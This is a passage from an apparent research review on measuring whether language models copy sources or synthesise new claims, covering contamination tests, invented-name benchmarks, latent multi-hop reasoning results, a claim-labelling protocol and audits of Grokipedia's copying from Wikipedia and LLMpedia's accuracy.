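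Researchers also use cutoffs to look for contamination. If a model does worse on questions from after its cutoff, it may have memorized the earlier ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* (2025) that the result depends on how the questions are written. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Across eight models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher after the cutoff than before it. When they instead blanked out key terms in abstracts from the same collection, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points in three of the models.

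The models may well have read the older papers, but this may not have helped them solve the reworded problems. If so, the reworded questions are the better test of reasoning, but a flat trend does not show that the models had never seen the papers. The small rise also suggests that the later questions were slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memory.

### Invented worlds and altered documents

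Another way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to change the names. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, to generate two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents. The sets have the same sentences and the same links between facts, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. A question in the real set is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" The answer is George Vancouver. In the invented set, Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Both versions require the same two steps, but no model has read about Veylan before.

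If $P_R$ is a model's score with real names and $P_S$ its score with invented ones, the knowledge advantage gap is

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

With no documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones, a gap of about 20 points. A single search of the documents widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the documents contain every fact needed. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the right documents along with some irrelevant ones, the gap vanished or reversed.

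The models could therefore combine unfamiliar facts about as well as familiar ones, but they were worse at finding the unfamiliar ones. In a related task, a model had to move between pages by clicking links. In the real-world version, GPT-5-mini mentioned people or places it had not yet come across in 48% of its steps. Memory can thus raise accuracy by helping a model choose where to look, even when it supplies none of the claims in the answer, so the gap does not measure the share of answers that a model copied from memory.

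An evaluator can also keep the real names and alter a fact, as in the FaithEval questions used by Long and colleagues and the edited dates used by Abbas and colleagues. But if a passage states that Dante was born in Siena, a model that answers "Siena" has copied from the passage and one that answers "Florence" has copied from its training data, so neither answer is synthesis.

Altering a premise and asking for a consequence would also test synthesis. Dante was born in 1265 and died in 1321, aged 56. If the passage changes his birth year to 1255 and the question is how old he was when he died, the model has to calculate the answer, because neither the passage nor the training text gives his age as 66.

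Like FaithEval, such a question would count following the text as correct, so a model that noticed the error and gave Dante's true age would be marked wrong. Invented names avoid this problem but remove useful clues, such as a surname that hints at a birthplace. Accuracy in an invented world may therefore understate what a model could infer about a real but obscure person.

### Questions that combine several facts

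Some tests use real facts that the model learned in training and ask it to combine them in a way that no document is likely to contain. These tests need to rule out shortcuts. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But training text often mentions Johansson together with the United States, so the model could reach the answer by association. Careful designers therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer appear together in a large body of text.

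Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, apply a similar rule to chains of facts from Wikidata. They discard any chain in which two entities that are not neighbors in the chain are directly linked in the database. They also test each model only on chains whose individual facts it can recall. The models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. In one condition they rely on memory, and in another the prompt contains the facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains.

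On questions that required chaining two facts, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 100% correctly when the facts were in the prompt but only 37% to 64% from memory. With four or more facts, accuracy from memory was 12% or less. Even the two-fact results may overstate how well the models combine facts from memory, because a single training text may contain the whole answer. For the question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", Wikidata may have no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, but an article about the film could easily mention both.

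Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoided most such overlaps by joining unrelated facts. For example, models had to name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. Probably no document links Pushkin to goldenrod, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing out any steps.

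| Model | Two steps (% correct) | Three steps (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. The results for the two newer models come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. This irrelevant filler apparently lets the model do more computation, and without it Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so any answer with visible reasoning was counted as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

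In a controlled experiment reported in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a named friend and enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. After the models had trained on practice questions, the team asked them two-step questions about people in this group whom the practice had left out. The best accuracy was 76% for a GPT-2 model and 78% for a Llama-style model of similar size. For people whose facts had only appeared separately, accuracy never rose above 2%.

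Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person in a single step only if its training text has already done so for that person. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Balesni and colleagues found some success in larger models when one of the two facts was real. Greenblatt's results do not refute the conclusion, because Nobel laureates, elements and US states appear in many statements that combine facts about them, even if Pushkin and Nebraska do not appear in the same one. The training text might contain no such statement about an obscure astronomer.

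Because these tests ban written reasoning, failing one is only weak evidence that a system could not produce the same claim in a paragraph.

### Conclusions that depend on the balance of the evidence

Each step in a chain of facts has one right answer. Reviewing research is harder because the sources may disagree, and the right conclusion depends on how many sources support each position and how good they are. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models combine such sources, using film reviews and medical trials.

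In one medical example, a trial found that ibuprofen was twice as likely as acetaminophen to stop a child's migraine within two hours. Another trial found ibuprofen effective, particularly in boys. The Cochrane review of these trials concluded that low-quality evidence from two small trials suggests a benefit. The trials' own conclusions don't include this caution, so a summary could repeat them accurately and still leave the reader more confident than the evidence warrants.

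For films, the target was the percentage of critics who liked the film. A trained classifier estimated how positive each summary was, and DeYoung and colleagues correlated these estimates with the percentages. They then deleted some of the positive or negative reviews of films that had divided the critics, to see whether the summaries changed accordingly. QT, one of the systems in the table, only selects representative sentences from the reviews.

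| System | Correlation, all reviews | Correlation, some reviews deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 |
| QT | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| Human-written summaries | 0.836 | |

GPT-4 did best on the full sets and beat the human summaries, but its summaries were about four times as long, which may have made their tone easier to measure. Its correlation dropped sharply when the reviews changed. DeYoung and colleagues suggest models may have memorized the original summaries. GPT-4 might also have known a film's reputation and relied on that. Most of the models also changed their verdict when the same reviews were reordered.

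QT, a program that only copies sentences, matched or beat every model except GPT-4 on the full sets, and beat all of them after the deletions. One well-chosen quotation can convey the average opinion, so a system can score high on this test without composing anything.

The medical results are harder to use. A program called RobotReviewer classified each summary by whether it reported a significant effect, and its classifications of the human-written summaries matched the statistics only 68.6% of the time. About two-thirds of the reviews had found no significant effect, so always answering "no effect" would have scored about the same.

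DeYoung and colleagues improved the film summaries by generating several and keeping the one whose tone best matched the average of the reviews. For the model PRIMERA, the correlation rose from 0.780 to 0.880. With this method, a separate program calculates the balance of opinion and the model only supplies the wording.

The systems that Jung and colleagues tested in 2026 still had difficulty weighing evidence. The researchers read 20 logs of agents at work and found failures of synthesis in 18, including overstated certainty and effect sizes that no retrieved source contained. Only six logs had errors in finding or choosing sources. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, had open access to the published reviews and scored 0.522, but about half of its conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review.

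### Research-writing benchmarks

Other benchmarks require a whole piece of scholarly writing. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) gives a system information about a recent paper, and the system has to find earlier research itself and write the paper's related-work section. Automated metrics score the result on knowledge synthesis, retrieval quality and verifiability. The organizers planned to issue new papers every month.

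Restatement can satisfy two of these three dimensions, retrieval and verifiability. A section that finds the right ten papers and gives each an accurate, cited sentence would do well on both. A reader might most value a sentence such as "The two surveys disagree because they used different star catalogs". If neither survey mentions the other, no single citation supports that sentence, and a checker that compares it with one source at a time may mark it as unsupported. Whether a new conclusion raises the section's score therefore depends on how the synthesis metric treats it. A metric that mainly checks whether the section covers the important points would give a restatement full credit.

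The task also allows ordinary copying. Jung and colleagues list DeepScholar-Bench among the benchmarks that do not block access to the reference answer. The papers are public, so a system with open web access could find the original related-work section and reword it. The same doubts apply to STORM, a system that researches and drafts Wikipedia-style articles, when its articles are judged by how well they match existing ones.

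Benchmarks that compare a system's conclusions with an expert's give the highest score for reproducing what people have already found, and can penalize a system for improving on it. In the Cochrane test, a correct conclusion that the reviewers had missed would count as unsupported, and in *BioStudyBench* a better analysis than the published one could give a result outside the accepted interval.

### Claims that need no source to check

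Some claims can be checked without any reference text. A proof-checking program verifies a formal mathematical proof step by step from fixed rules, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone has written about the theorem. Similarly, tests can check code and a calculator can check sums.

A system can be accurate without a source to copy, at least in a field where a program can reject every faulty step. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The problems were new, so AlphaProof's training text is unlikely to have contained the solutions. A model also can't guess a long proof the way it might guess whether a statement is true.

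Proof checking establishes that a result is true but not where its ideas came from. Suppose a mathematician describes an unpublished method to a chatbot, and a later model from the same company uses that method to prove a theorem. The proof is valid whether the model learned the method from the conversation or found it independently. Because the method was never published, searching the web or a public corpus could not distinguish these cases. The company would hold most of the evidence that might, such as prompts and training records.

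### A protocol for reporting copied and new claims

None of these designs rules out all copying, but an evaluator can combine them with ordinary claim checking. The following procedure would take more work than producing a single factuality score, mostly because of the labeling.

1. **Run each task three times.** Give the system no sources, then sources with every page that states the answer blocked, then all sources. Log every page it opens. In the Cochrane test, these three runs showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from searching except access to the answer.
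2. **Label each atomic claim by its relation to the sources.** The labels are verbatim copy, restatement, claim joined from several sources, inference, and no source found. Keep the last label separate, because a claim with no visible source may come from the training text. Including some subjects from after the cutoff, or invented ones, gives an estimate of how often that happens.
3. **Check truth against different evidence.** If a web page is the source of a claim, the same page can't also confirm it. Original records, a recalculation or a proof checker can.
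4. **Report results for each label.** Give the number of claims, the precision and the true rate. The true rate matters most for new claims, which a reference collection will often leave undecided.
5. **Compare systems at equal levels of copying.** Either weight the results for each label to a common mix, or run each system at several levels of copying and compare the curves, as Ladhak and colleagues did with effective faithfulness.

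The hypothetical systems X and Y, which both score 90% overall, show what the last two steps add. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 claims from each system and classifies them only as copied or new.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Copied claims | 900 | 200 |
| Copied claims correct (%) | 95 | 95 |
| New claims | 100 | 800 |
| New claims correct (%) | 45 ± 10 | 89 ± 2 |
| Accuracy if half of the claims were new (%) | 70 | 92 |

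The margins are approximate 95% confidence intervals. Systems that copy heavily need larger samples because few of their claims are new. In a sample of 100 claims, System X would have about ten new ones, and the margin on its 45% accuracy for new claims would grow to about 31 points. An evaluator can save effort by first labeling a large sample of claims as copied or new, then checking the truth of all the new claims but only some of the copied ones.

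Weighting both systems' scores to the same mix of copied and new claims assumes that the new claims are equally hard for both. That is doubtful when each system chooses what to write, because a cautious system may attempt only easy inferences. Giving both systems the same sources and the same questions, whose answers no source states, removes most of this difference. The evaluator should then count refusals separately from errors, because a system could otherwise raise its accuracy on new claims by making very few of them.

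## Grokipedia and its copied Wikipedia text

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company xAI, contains some text copied directly from Wikipedia and some written by Grok, xAI's language model. Both appear under the Grokipedia name, often with the label "Fact-checked by Grok". A reader who checks a few articles and finds them accurate may therefore have tested the work of Wikipedia's volunteers more than Grok's.

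### Launch, halt and restart

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, roughly 12% as many as English Wikipedia. Musk presented it as an alternative to what he considered Wikipedia's left-wing bias. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports how Musk described the method. His team told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. Grok therefore had a human-written text to start from on almost every subject. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, could match nearly all of the launch entries to Wikipedia pages with the same title.

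The site then grew quickly. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, a second version launched in December 2025. By August 2026, Grokipedia listed more than six million articles, but it had stopped changing. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March and no updates after 24 April. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes in the text. Readers could still suggest corrections, but 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Even the page on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not mention the company's stock market debut in June.

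Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from 30 September, says that Grok was again rechecking entries and processing suggestions. In *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026), the blogger Camestros Felapton noticed that the site now recorded deaths since April but still had many errors on less prominent pages.

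Most research on Grokipedia describes the version from October and November 2025, so its figures for copying may not hold for the five million articles that xAI added later or the articles that Grok rewrote in March.

### How much of the text came from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within three days of its launch. About 56% had a footer stating that Grokipedia had adapted the content from Wikipedia. They cut each article into overlapping 250-token passages, used a small language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists to score similarity, with identical passages scoring 1. The mean similarity to Wikipedia's article on the same subject was 0.90 for articles with the footer and 0.77 for the rest.

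A similarity of 0.77 does not mean that Grok copied 77% of the text. Two people writing independently about the same power station would mention many of the same facts, so their articles would also be similar in meaning. Triedman and Mantzarlis do not report a similarity score for such a pair.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than the footer crediting Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal had no footer, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996". The footer can also appear on text that Grok has rewritten. The entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David had one, although Grok had replaced a long sentence listing her films with a more readable summary. Similarity to Wikipedia was highest in the introduction and fell steadily through the article, so an entry could begin as a near-copy and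 end as mostly new text.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared the wording and meaning of 17,790 matched pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia. One measure was the number of three-word sequences that two articles share, divided by the number in whichever article has fewer. It averaged 37% but ranged from 0.5% to 100%. Most of the measures showed two distinct groups of articles, one very close to Wikipedia and one far from it, so few articles are near the average.

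*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised 2026) reports that in the later published version of this study, about a third of the entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. That is a smaller share of near-copies than the 56% with a footer would suggest. The choice of pages probably explains much of the difference, because heavily edited pages are often about disputed subjects. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent editing conflicts. Triedman and Mantzarlis found no footer on 93.1% of the entries about subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial.

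Grokipedia's entries were also much less likely to have the footer when the Wikipedia article on the same subject was highly rated than when it was short and basic. Copied and rewritten entries therefore differ in subject and in the quality of the corresponding Wikipedia article. If one group contained more errors, copying would be only one possible reason.

### The sources behind copied and new text

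Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources rated by reliability, with "blacklisted" as the worst rating. The table shows how many articles cited at least one blacklisted source at launch. Triedman and Mantzarlis report the figures for entries without a footer. The approximate figures for entries with a footer follow from those and each site's totals.

| Grokipedia entries | Grokipedia: cites a blacklisted source (%) | Wikipedia, same subjects (%) |
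|---|---|---|
| With the Wikipedia footer | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Without the footer | 11.7 | 0.9 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from entries without the footer. Length may explain part of it, since a longer article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. The median entry without a footer had an outline 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's. But length can't explain the whole change in sourcing, because sources that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" also made up a larger share of citations across the whole site, at 5.4% for Grokipedia and 2.9% for Wikipedia. These ratings cover only a minority of the sources that either site cites, and a poor source can still be right about a particular fact.

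Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles from September 2026. They used Wikipedia's most-revised pages, so the sample is not typical of either site. Academic work made up 26.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 9.9% of Grokipedia's. Posts, forum comments and other material from private individuals made up 1.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 6.6% of Grokipedia's.

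Grokipedia had also begun to cite itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 such citations in 29 of the 1,000 articles. These made up only about 0.1% of all its citations, but the affected articles had an average of about nine each. A citation from one Grokipedia entry to another adds no independent evidence, since Grok may have copied the cited entry from Wikipedia or invented the claim.

The same researchers found no self-citations in 69 articles from November 2025. This is weak evidence that the practice is new, because if 2.9% of articles had contained self-citations all along, a random sample of 69 would have missed them about 13% of the time.

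Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia at launch had 1,050 links to public conversations with the Grok chatbot. Its entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited one for a statement about a food contamination scandal. In that conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A checker that only looked for a matching passage would find it in the conversation, because the same family of models had written both the claim and its source.

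### Errors in individual entries

The large studies compared wording, meaning and sources, but did not check whether the articles were true. Yasseri and Mohammadi state that their measures do not assess factual accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski did compare accuracy, and Grokipedia had a lower true rate than LLMpedia, although its wording was closer to Wikipedia's. Most evidence about where the errors occur comes from people who read particular entries closely.

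Tuquero found that many entries were almost entirely Wikipedia's text, and that the problems were mostly in what Grok had changed or added. A plagiarism checker rated the entry on "Monday" a 96% match, but Grokipedia had dropped all 22 of Wikipedia's references. The facts were no less accurate than before, but readers could no longer use the references to check them. The entry on the "culminating point", a military concept, used copied text but cited the wrong chapter of a book by Carl von Clausewitz.

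In the entry on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had added that her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. An article published before the death can't support the claim, but the claim may still be true. An audit would need to record separately whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

PolitiFact also wrongly faulted Grokipedia's account of the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented, and withdrew the criticism in December 2025. Human checkers' verdicts need checking too, especially when the checkers expect to find errors.

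In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage (2026) found that the basic biography in his Grokipedia entry was accurate but the section on controversies was badly wrong. The biography appeared to be a light rewording of Wikipedia and his official web pages, with correct details added from other sites, such as the level of honors on his degree. The controversies section described a July 2020 article by Savage and a reply in *National Review*, neither of which exists. Savage had actually criticized articles by a writer at that magazine, who conceded the main point and corrected it. Grokipedia's footnote linked to the page with the concession.

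Grok had thus found a real dispute and a relevant source, then reversed who had criticized whom. It made a similar error about a dispute with the *Washington Examiner*, writing that the *Examiner* had sought a retraction from Savage, when Savage and a lawyer for the *Times* had sought one from the *Examiner*. Savage believes that instructions to include conservative criticism led Grok to invent some where it found too little. That is plausible, but xAI has not published enough about its instructions for outsiders to test it.

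A later correction request, focused on one false claim, succeeded. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage reports that Grok approved deleting the claim and cited a Justice Department press release and Savage's own blog post. The correction was right, but it depended partly on the entry's subject having published a rebuttal that Grok could find.

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and now teaches journalism at Duke University, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). Only seven appeared to be pure inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College.

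Wikipedia's article on Adair has about 700 words and, by his account, no errors. If the version Grok used was equally accurate, Grok introduced all 32 errors when it reworded the article, took material from other pages or made something up. The error rate is unknown because Adair did not count the correct claims. The Grokipedia entry also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, so a fair count would require deciding whether to count a repeated claim once or every time.

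A separate Grokipedia entry combined Bill Adair, the journalist who created PolitiFact, with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and manager who died in 2002. According to the entry, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before becoming a journalist and creating PolitiFact. Many of these statements are true of one man or the other, as in the Dick Hanley biography that Chiang and Lee described. Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, argues that such mix-ups are much more common in AI output than outright invention.

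Grok can also add to an error it takes from a source. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta traced a false statement in her own Grokipedia entry to written testimony submitted to Congress. She writes that the testimony already contained a falsehood about her, and that Grok added a connection to Twitter's handling of a news story, which the testimony had not alleged. Faithful restatement would have repeated only the first error. The correction took about two weeks after she reported it.

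These are all selected cases, because Savage, Adair and DiResta chose entries about themselves, and people are more likely to write about a bad entry than a good one. All three also have public records of political dispute or fact-checking, which may make their entries more likely to include the kind of section that went wrong in Savage's. However, they know the facts of their own lives better than most checkers would.

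*Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) is more favorable to Grokipedia than some other close readings. In it, a specialist concentrates on the sections about the form's modern revival and calls them surprisingly accurate, though "dangerously almost accurate". The specialist found mistakes but no outright inventions. Grok had plenty of existing material to restate, including the specialist's own work, which the entry cited frequently.

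### Error rates for copied, restated and added claims

These cases suggest that copied text is the most reliable part of Grokipedia and that errors cluster in what Grok adds. Testing this would require a random sample of articles and separate error rates for claims that Grok copied from Wikipedia, restated from it, or added. An auditor would have to label each claim, as in the reporting protocol described earlier, because the footer is unreliable and one article can contain all three kinds.

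Checking both the claim and the Wikipedia text that Grok started from against independent evidence gives six possible outcomes.

| | Correct in Grokipedia | Wrong in Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in Wikipedia | Preserved | Error introduced by Grok |
| Wrong in Wikipedia | Corrected by Grok | Error kept or replaced by another |
| Absent from Wikipedia | Correct addition | Wrong addition |

The audit should count corrections because fixing Wikipedia's mistakes was one of Musk's stated aims. None of the checks above counted corrections, so they could not show whether Grok removed more errors from existing text than it introduced.

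To identify errors that Grokipedia inherited from Wikipedia, an auditor needs the Wikipedia version from the date of copying. Suppose Wikipedia had Marwick's year of birth wrong when Grok copied its article, and an editor corrected it in May 2026. Grokipedia would have kept the wrong year at least until updates resumed in September. If the auditor compared the entry with the current Wikipedia article, the mistake would look like Grok's.

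Grokipedia's overall accuracy could improve just because xAI copied more from Wikipedia, and an evaluation would miss this without separate error rates for copied, restated and added claims. Suppose 1% of copied claims, 3% of restated claims and 12% of added claims are wrong. If these make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the text, the overall error rate is 3.6%. If xAI then imports enough Wikipedia articles to change the shares to 90%, 5% and 5%, the rate falls to 1.65%, even though Grok writes no more accurately than before.

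The sample also has to cover whole articles. Introductions tend to be closest to Wikipedia, so an auditor who checked only those would probably test mostly copied and restated claims. In Savage's entry, they could have missed the controversies section.

Finally, errors within one article are not independent. When Grok confuses two people, dozens of claims can be wrong at once. If an auditor checks $m$ claims in each article and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same article, $n$ claims are worth only about

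$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, checking 50 claims in each of 10 articles gives as much information as about 85 independent claims. Checking two claims in each of 250 articles gives as much as about 455. The auditor would still have to read enough of each article to notice when its claims belong to two different people.

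## Writing without a human-written starting text

When xAI launched Grokipedia, Grok had a Wikipedia article to start from on almost every subject. A system without such an article can write from memory alone, or search for documents about the subject and write from those. Research systems have seldom had to do either. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of 51 papers on generating Wikipedia content automatically, found that the systems relied mostly on content already in Wikipedia.

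Writing from memory and writing from search results both still depend on human text. A model that writes from memory was very probably trained on Wikipedia, and people wrote most of the documents that a search returns. But the system lacks a finished account of the subject, in which a human author has already chosen the facts, compared the sources and organized the material.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

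Saeed and Razniewski built LLMpedia by letting a model choose its own subjects. GPT-5-mini had no search tool at any stage. The process repeated four steps:

1. The model proposed section headings for a subject, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and wrote an article with links to other possible subjects.
2. A program merged different spellings of the same name, such as "U.S." and "US".
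3. The model discarded links too general for an article, such as "engineer".
4. A comparison of meanings picked out likely duplicates, such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", and the model decided whether to merge them. The remaining subjects joined the queue.

The run produced just over a million articles. About 96% of the accepted subjects were at least four links, or hops, away from Bush.

For the audit, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged them. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so an article's text could not influence which pages it was checked against. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 had subjects that Wikipedia covers. Of the claims in those 567 articles, 68.4% were judged true, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. Separate samples showed how the results changed with distance from Bush.

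| Hops from Bush | Articles checked | Subjects in Wikipedia (%) | Supported (%) | Refuted (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 184 | 92 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 168 | 84 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 134 | 67 | 72.6 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 111 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 102 | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

The true rate fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, although the first figure comes from only ten articles. Measured from hop 2, where the sample is much larger, the rate still fell by almost 29 points. A rise in unverifiable claims accounts for nearly all of the decline, and the share of refuted claims hardly changed.

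The headline rate of 68.4% may be a few points too high. A person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the 33 "supported" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out. They might in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but supported claims are far more common in the full audit. If 4 in every 33 supported verdicts in the audit were wrong, the rate would fall by about 8 points, and mistakes in the other direction could restore only about 2. Four disagreements are too few for a precise correction, but a true rate nearer 62% is quite possible.

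The other 433 subjects in the random sample had no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski found usable pages about 311 of them on the websites they had selected, and these pages supported 57.6% of the claims. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 68.4%, because both the subjects and the evidence were different. For the random sample as a whole, the selected websites supported 56.5% of claims, which implies about 56% for the subjects that Wikipedia covers. Articles on subjects outside Wikipedia therefore did no worse when checked against the same websites.

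That comparison leaves out the 122 subjects with no usable page. If the audit had counted all their claims as unverifiable, the rate for subjects outside Wikipedia would be about 41%. Some of the missing subjects may not exist. In a second paper, which presents the LLMpedia website, Saeed and Razniewski warn that the process can produce articles about invented subjects. An article about an invented person would usually have no evidence to check it against, so the worst inventions could drop out of the audit without lowering the score.

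### Obscure knowledge or plausible invention

The accuracy of LLMpedia depends on the unverifiable claims. If $q$ is the share of them that are true, and the judge's other verdicts are right, the percentage of true claims about subjects in Wikipedia is

$$68.4 + 30.5\,q$$

This can be anything from 68.4% to 98.9%. At hop 6, the range is 56% to 99%.

In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski favor the upper end. They treat the unverifiable claims as knowledge missing from the evidence, a problem of coverage rather than hallucination. They are more cautious in their website paper, where they call the same claims "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell".

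The low refuted share is only weak support for the first reading, because an invented detail rarely contradicts the evidence. Suppose a model writes that Marwick spent two summers at an observatory in Uppsala, and her Wikipedia article covers only her birth and her directorship. The judge may mark a claim "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that conflicts with it, so the Uppsala claim is unverifiable whether or not it is true. Articles on more obscure subjects tend to be shorter, so they contain fewer statements that an invented detail could contradict. A model that invented more at each hop could therefore produce the same flat refuted share as a model that knew more than Wikipedia.

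A preliminary test is a reason to take the second reading seriously. With the same settings as the main run, but on a different sample of 500 articles, the judge found 89.5% of claims supported, 4.5% refuted and 6.0% unverifiable. The evidence therefore settled 94% of claims, and the refuted share was almost four times as high as in the main audit. When Saeed and Razniewski let the model reason for longer before writing, the refuted share rose to 8.2%, which they attribute to speculative detail. But the hop samples do not show the same pattern, since at hop 2 the evidence settled 86% of claims and refuted only 1.1%.

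Two searches for better evidence on particular claims gave opposite results. In LLMpedia's article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided. The selected websites supported five of those six. In a similar search by Min and colleagues for 30 ChatGPT claims, only three were true. LLMpedia's accuracy would be about 94% if five-sixths of its unverifiable claims were true, and about 71% if a tenth were. Neither example is representative, since the first is a showcase page about a well-documented event and the second comes from a much older model writing about little-known people.

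The answer probably differs by type of claim. Kalai and Vempala's result on arbitrary facts applies to an obscure person's date of birth, but not to the claim that an astronomer measured star positions, which a model could infer from the period and the profession. An auditor could sort the unverifiable claims into these types and check a sample of each in archives or specialist literature. This would be slow, but checking a few hundred claims would narrow the range considerably.

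### The retrieval-trap comparison

Saeed and Razniewski also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote the LLMpedia articles from memory, and the Grokipedia articles date from February 2026, before the site's mass rewrite in March. They use the term "retrieval trap" for a system that stays close to Wikipedia's wording without being more accurate.

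| Measure | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia (%) | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Refuted by Wikipedia (%) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Undecided on Wikipedia (%) | 13.3 | 19.1 |
| Supported by selected websites (%) | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| TF-IDF similarity to Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Similarity in meaning to Wikipedia | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Mean length (words) | 2,016 | 7,376 |

TF-IDF similarity compares how often two texts use each word, giving more weight to rare words. It is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

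The results indicate that one encyclopedia can be closer to Wikipedia's wording than another and still have a smaller share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so similarity in wording is a poor substitute for checking facts.

The low similarity in wording and high similarity in meaning do not show that LLMpedia's articles are independent of Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini could have produced this combination by restating Wikipedia articles from its training data or by writing independently. Saeed and Razniewski did not label any claim as copied or new, and a true rate of 86.0% is compatible with almost any mixture of the two.

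Checking claims against Wikipedia also favors LLMpedia. Grok searched the web as well as Wikipedia, and some Grokipedia articles still contained traces of its calls to outside tools. True claims that Grok found elsewhere would count against Grokipedia if Wikipedia did not mention them. When the selected websites supplied the evidence, LLMpedia's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9.

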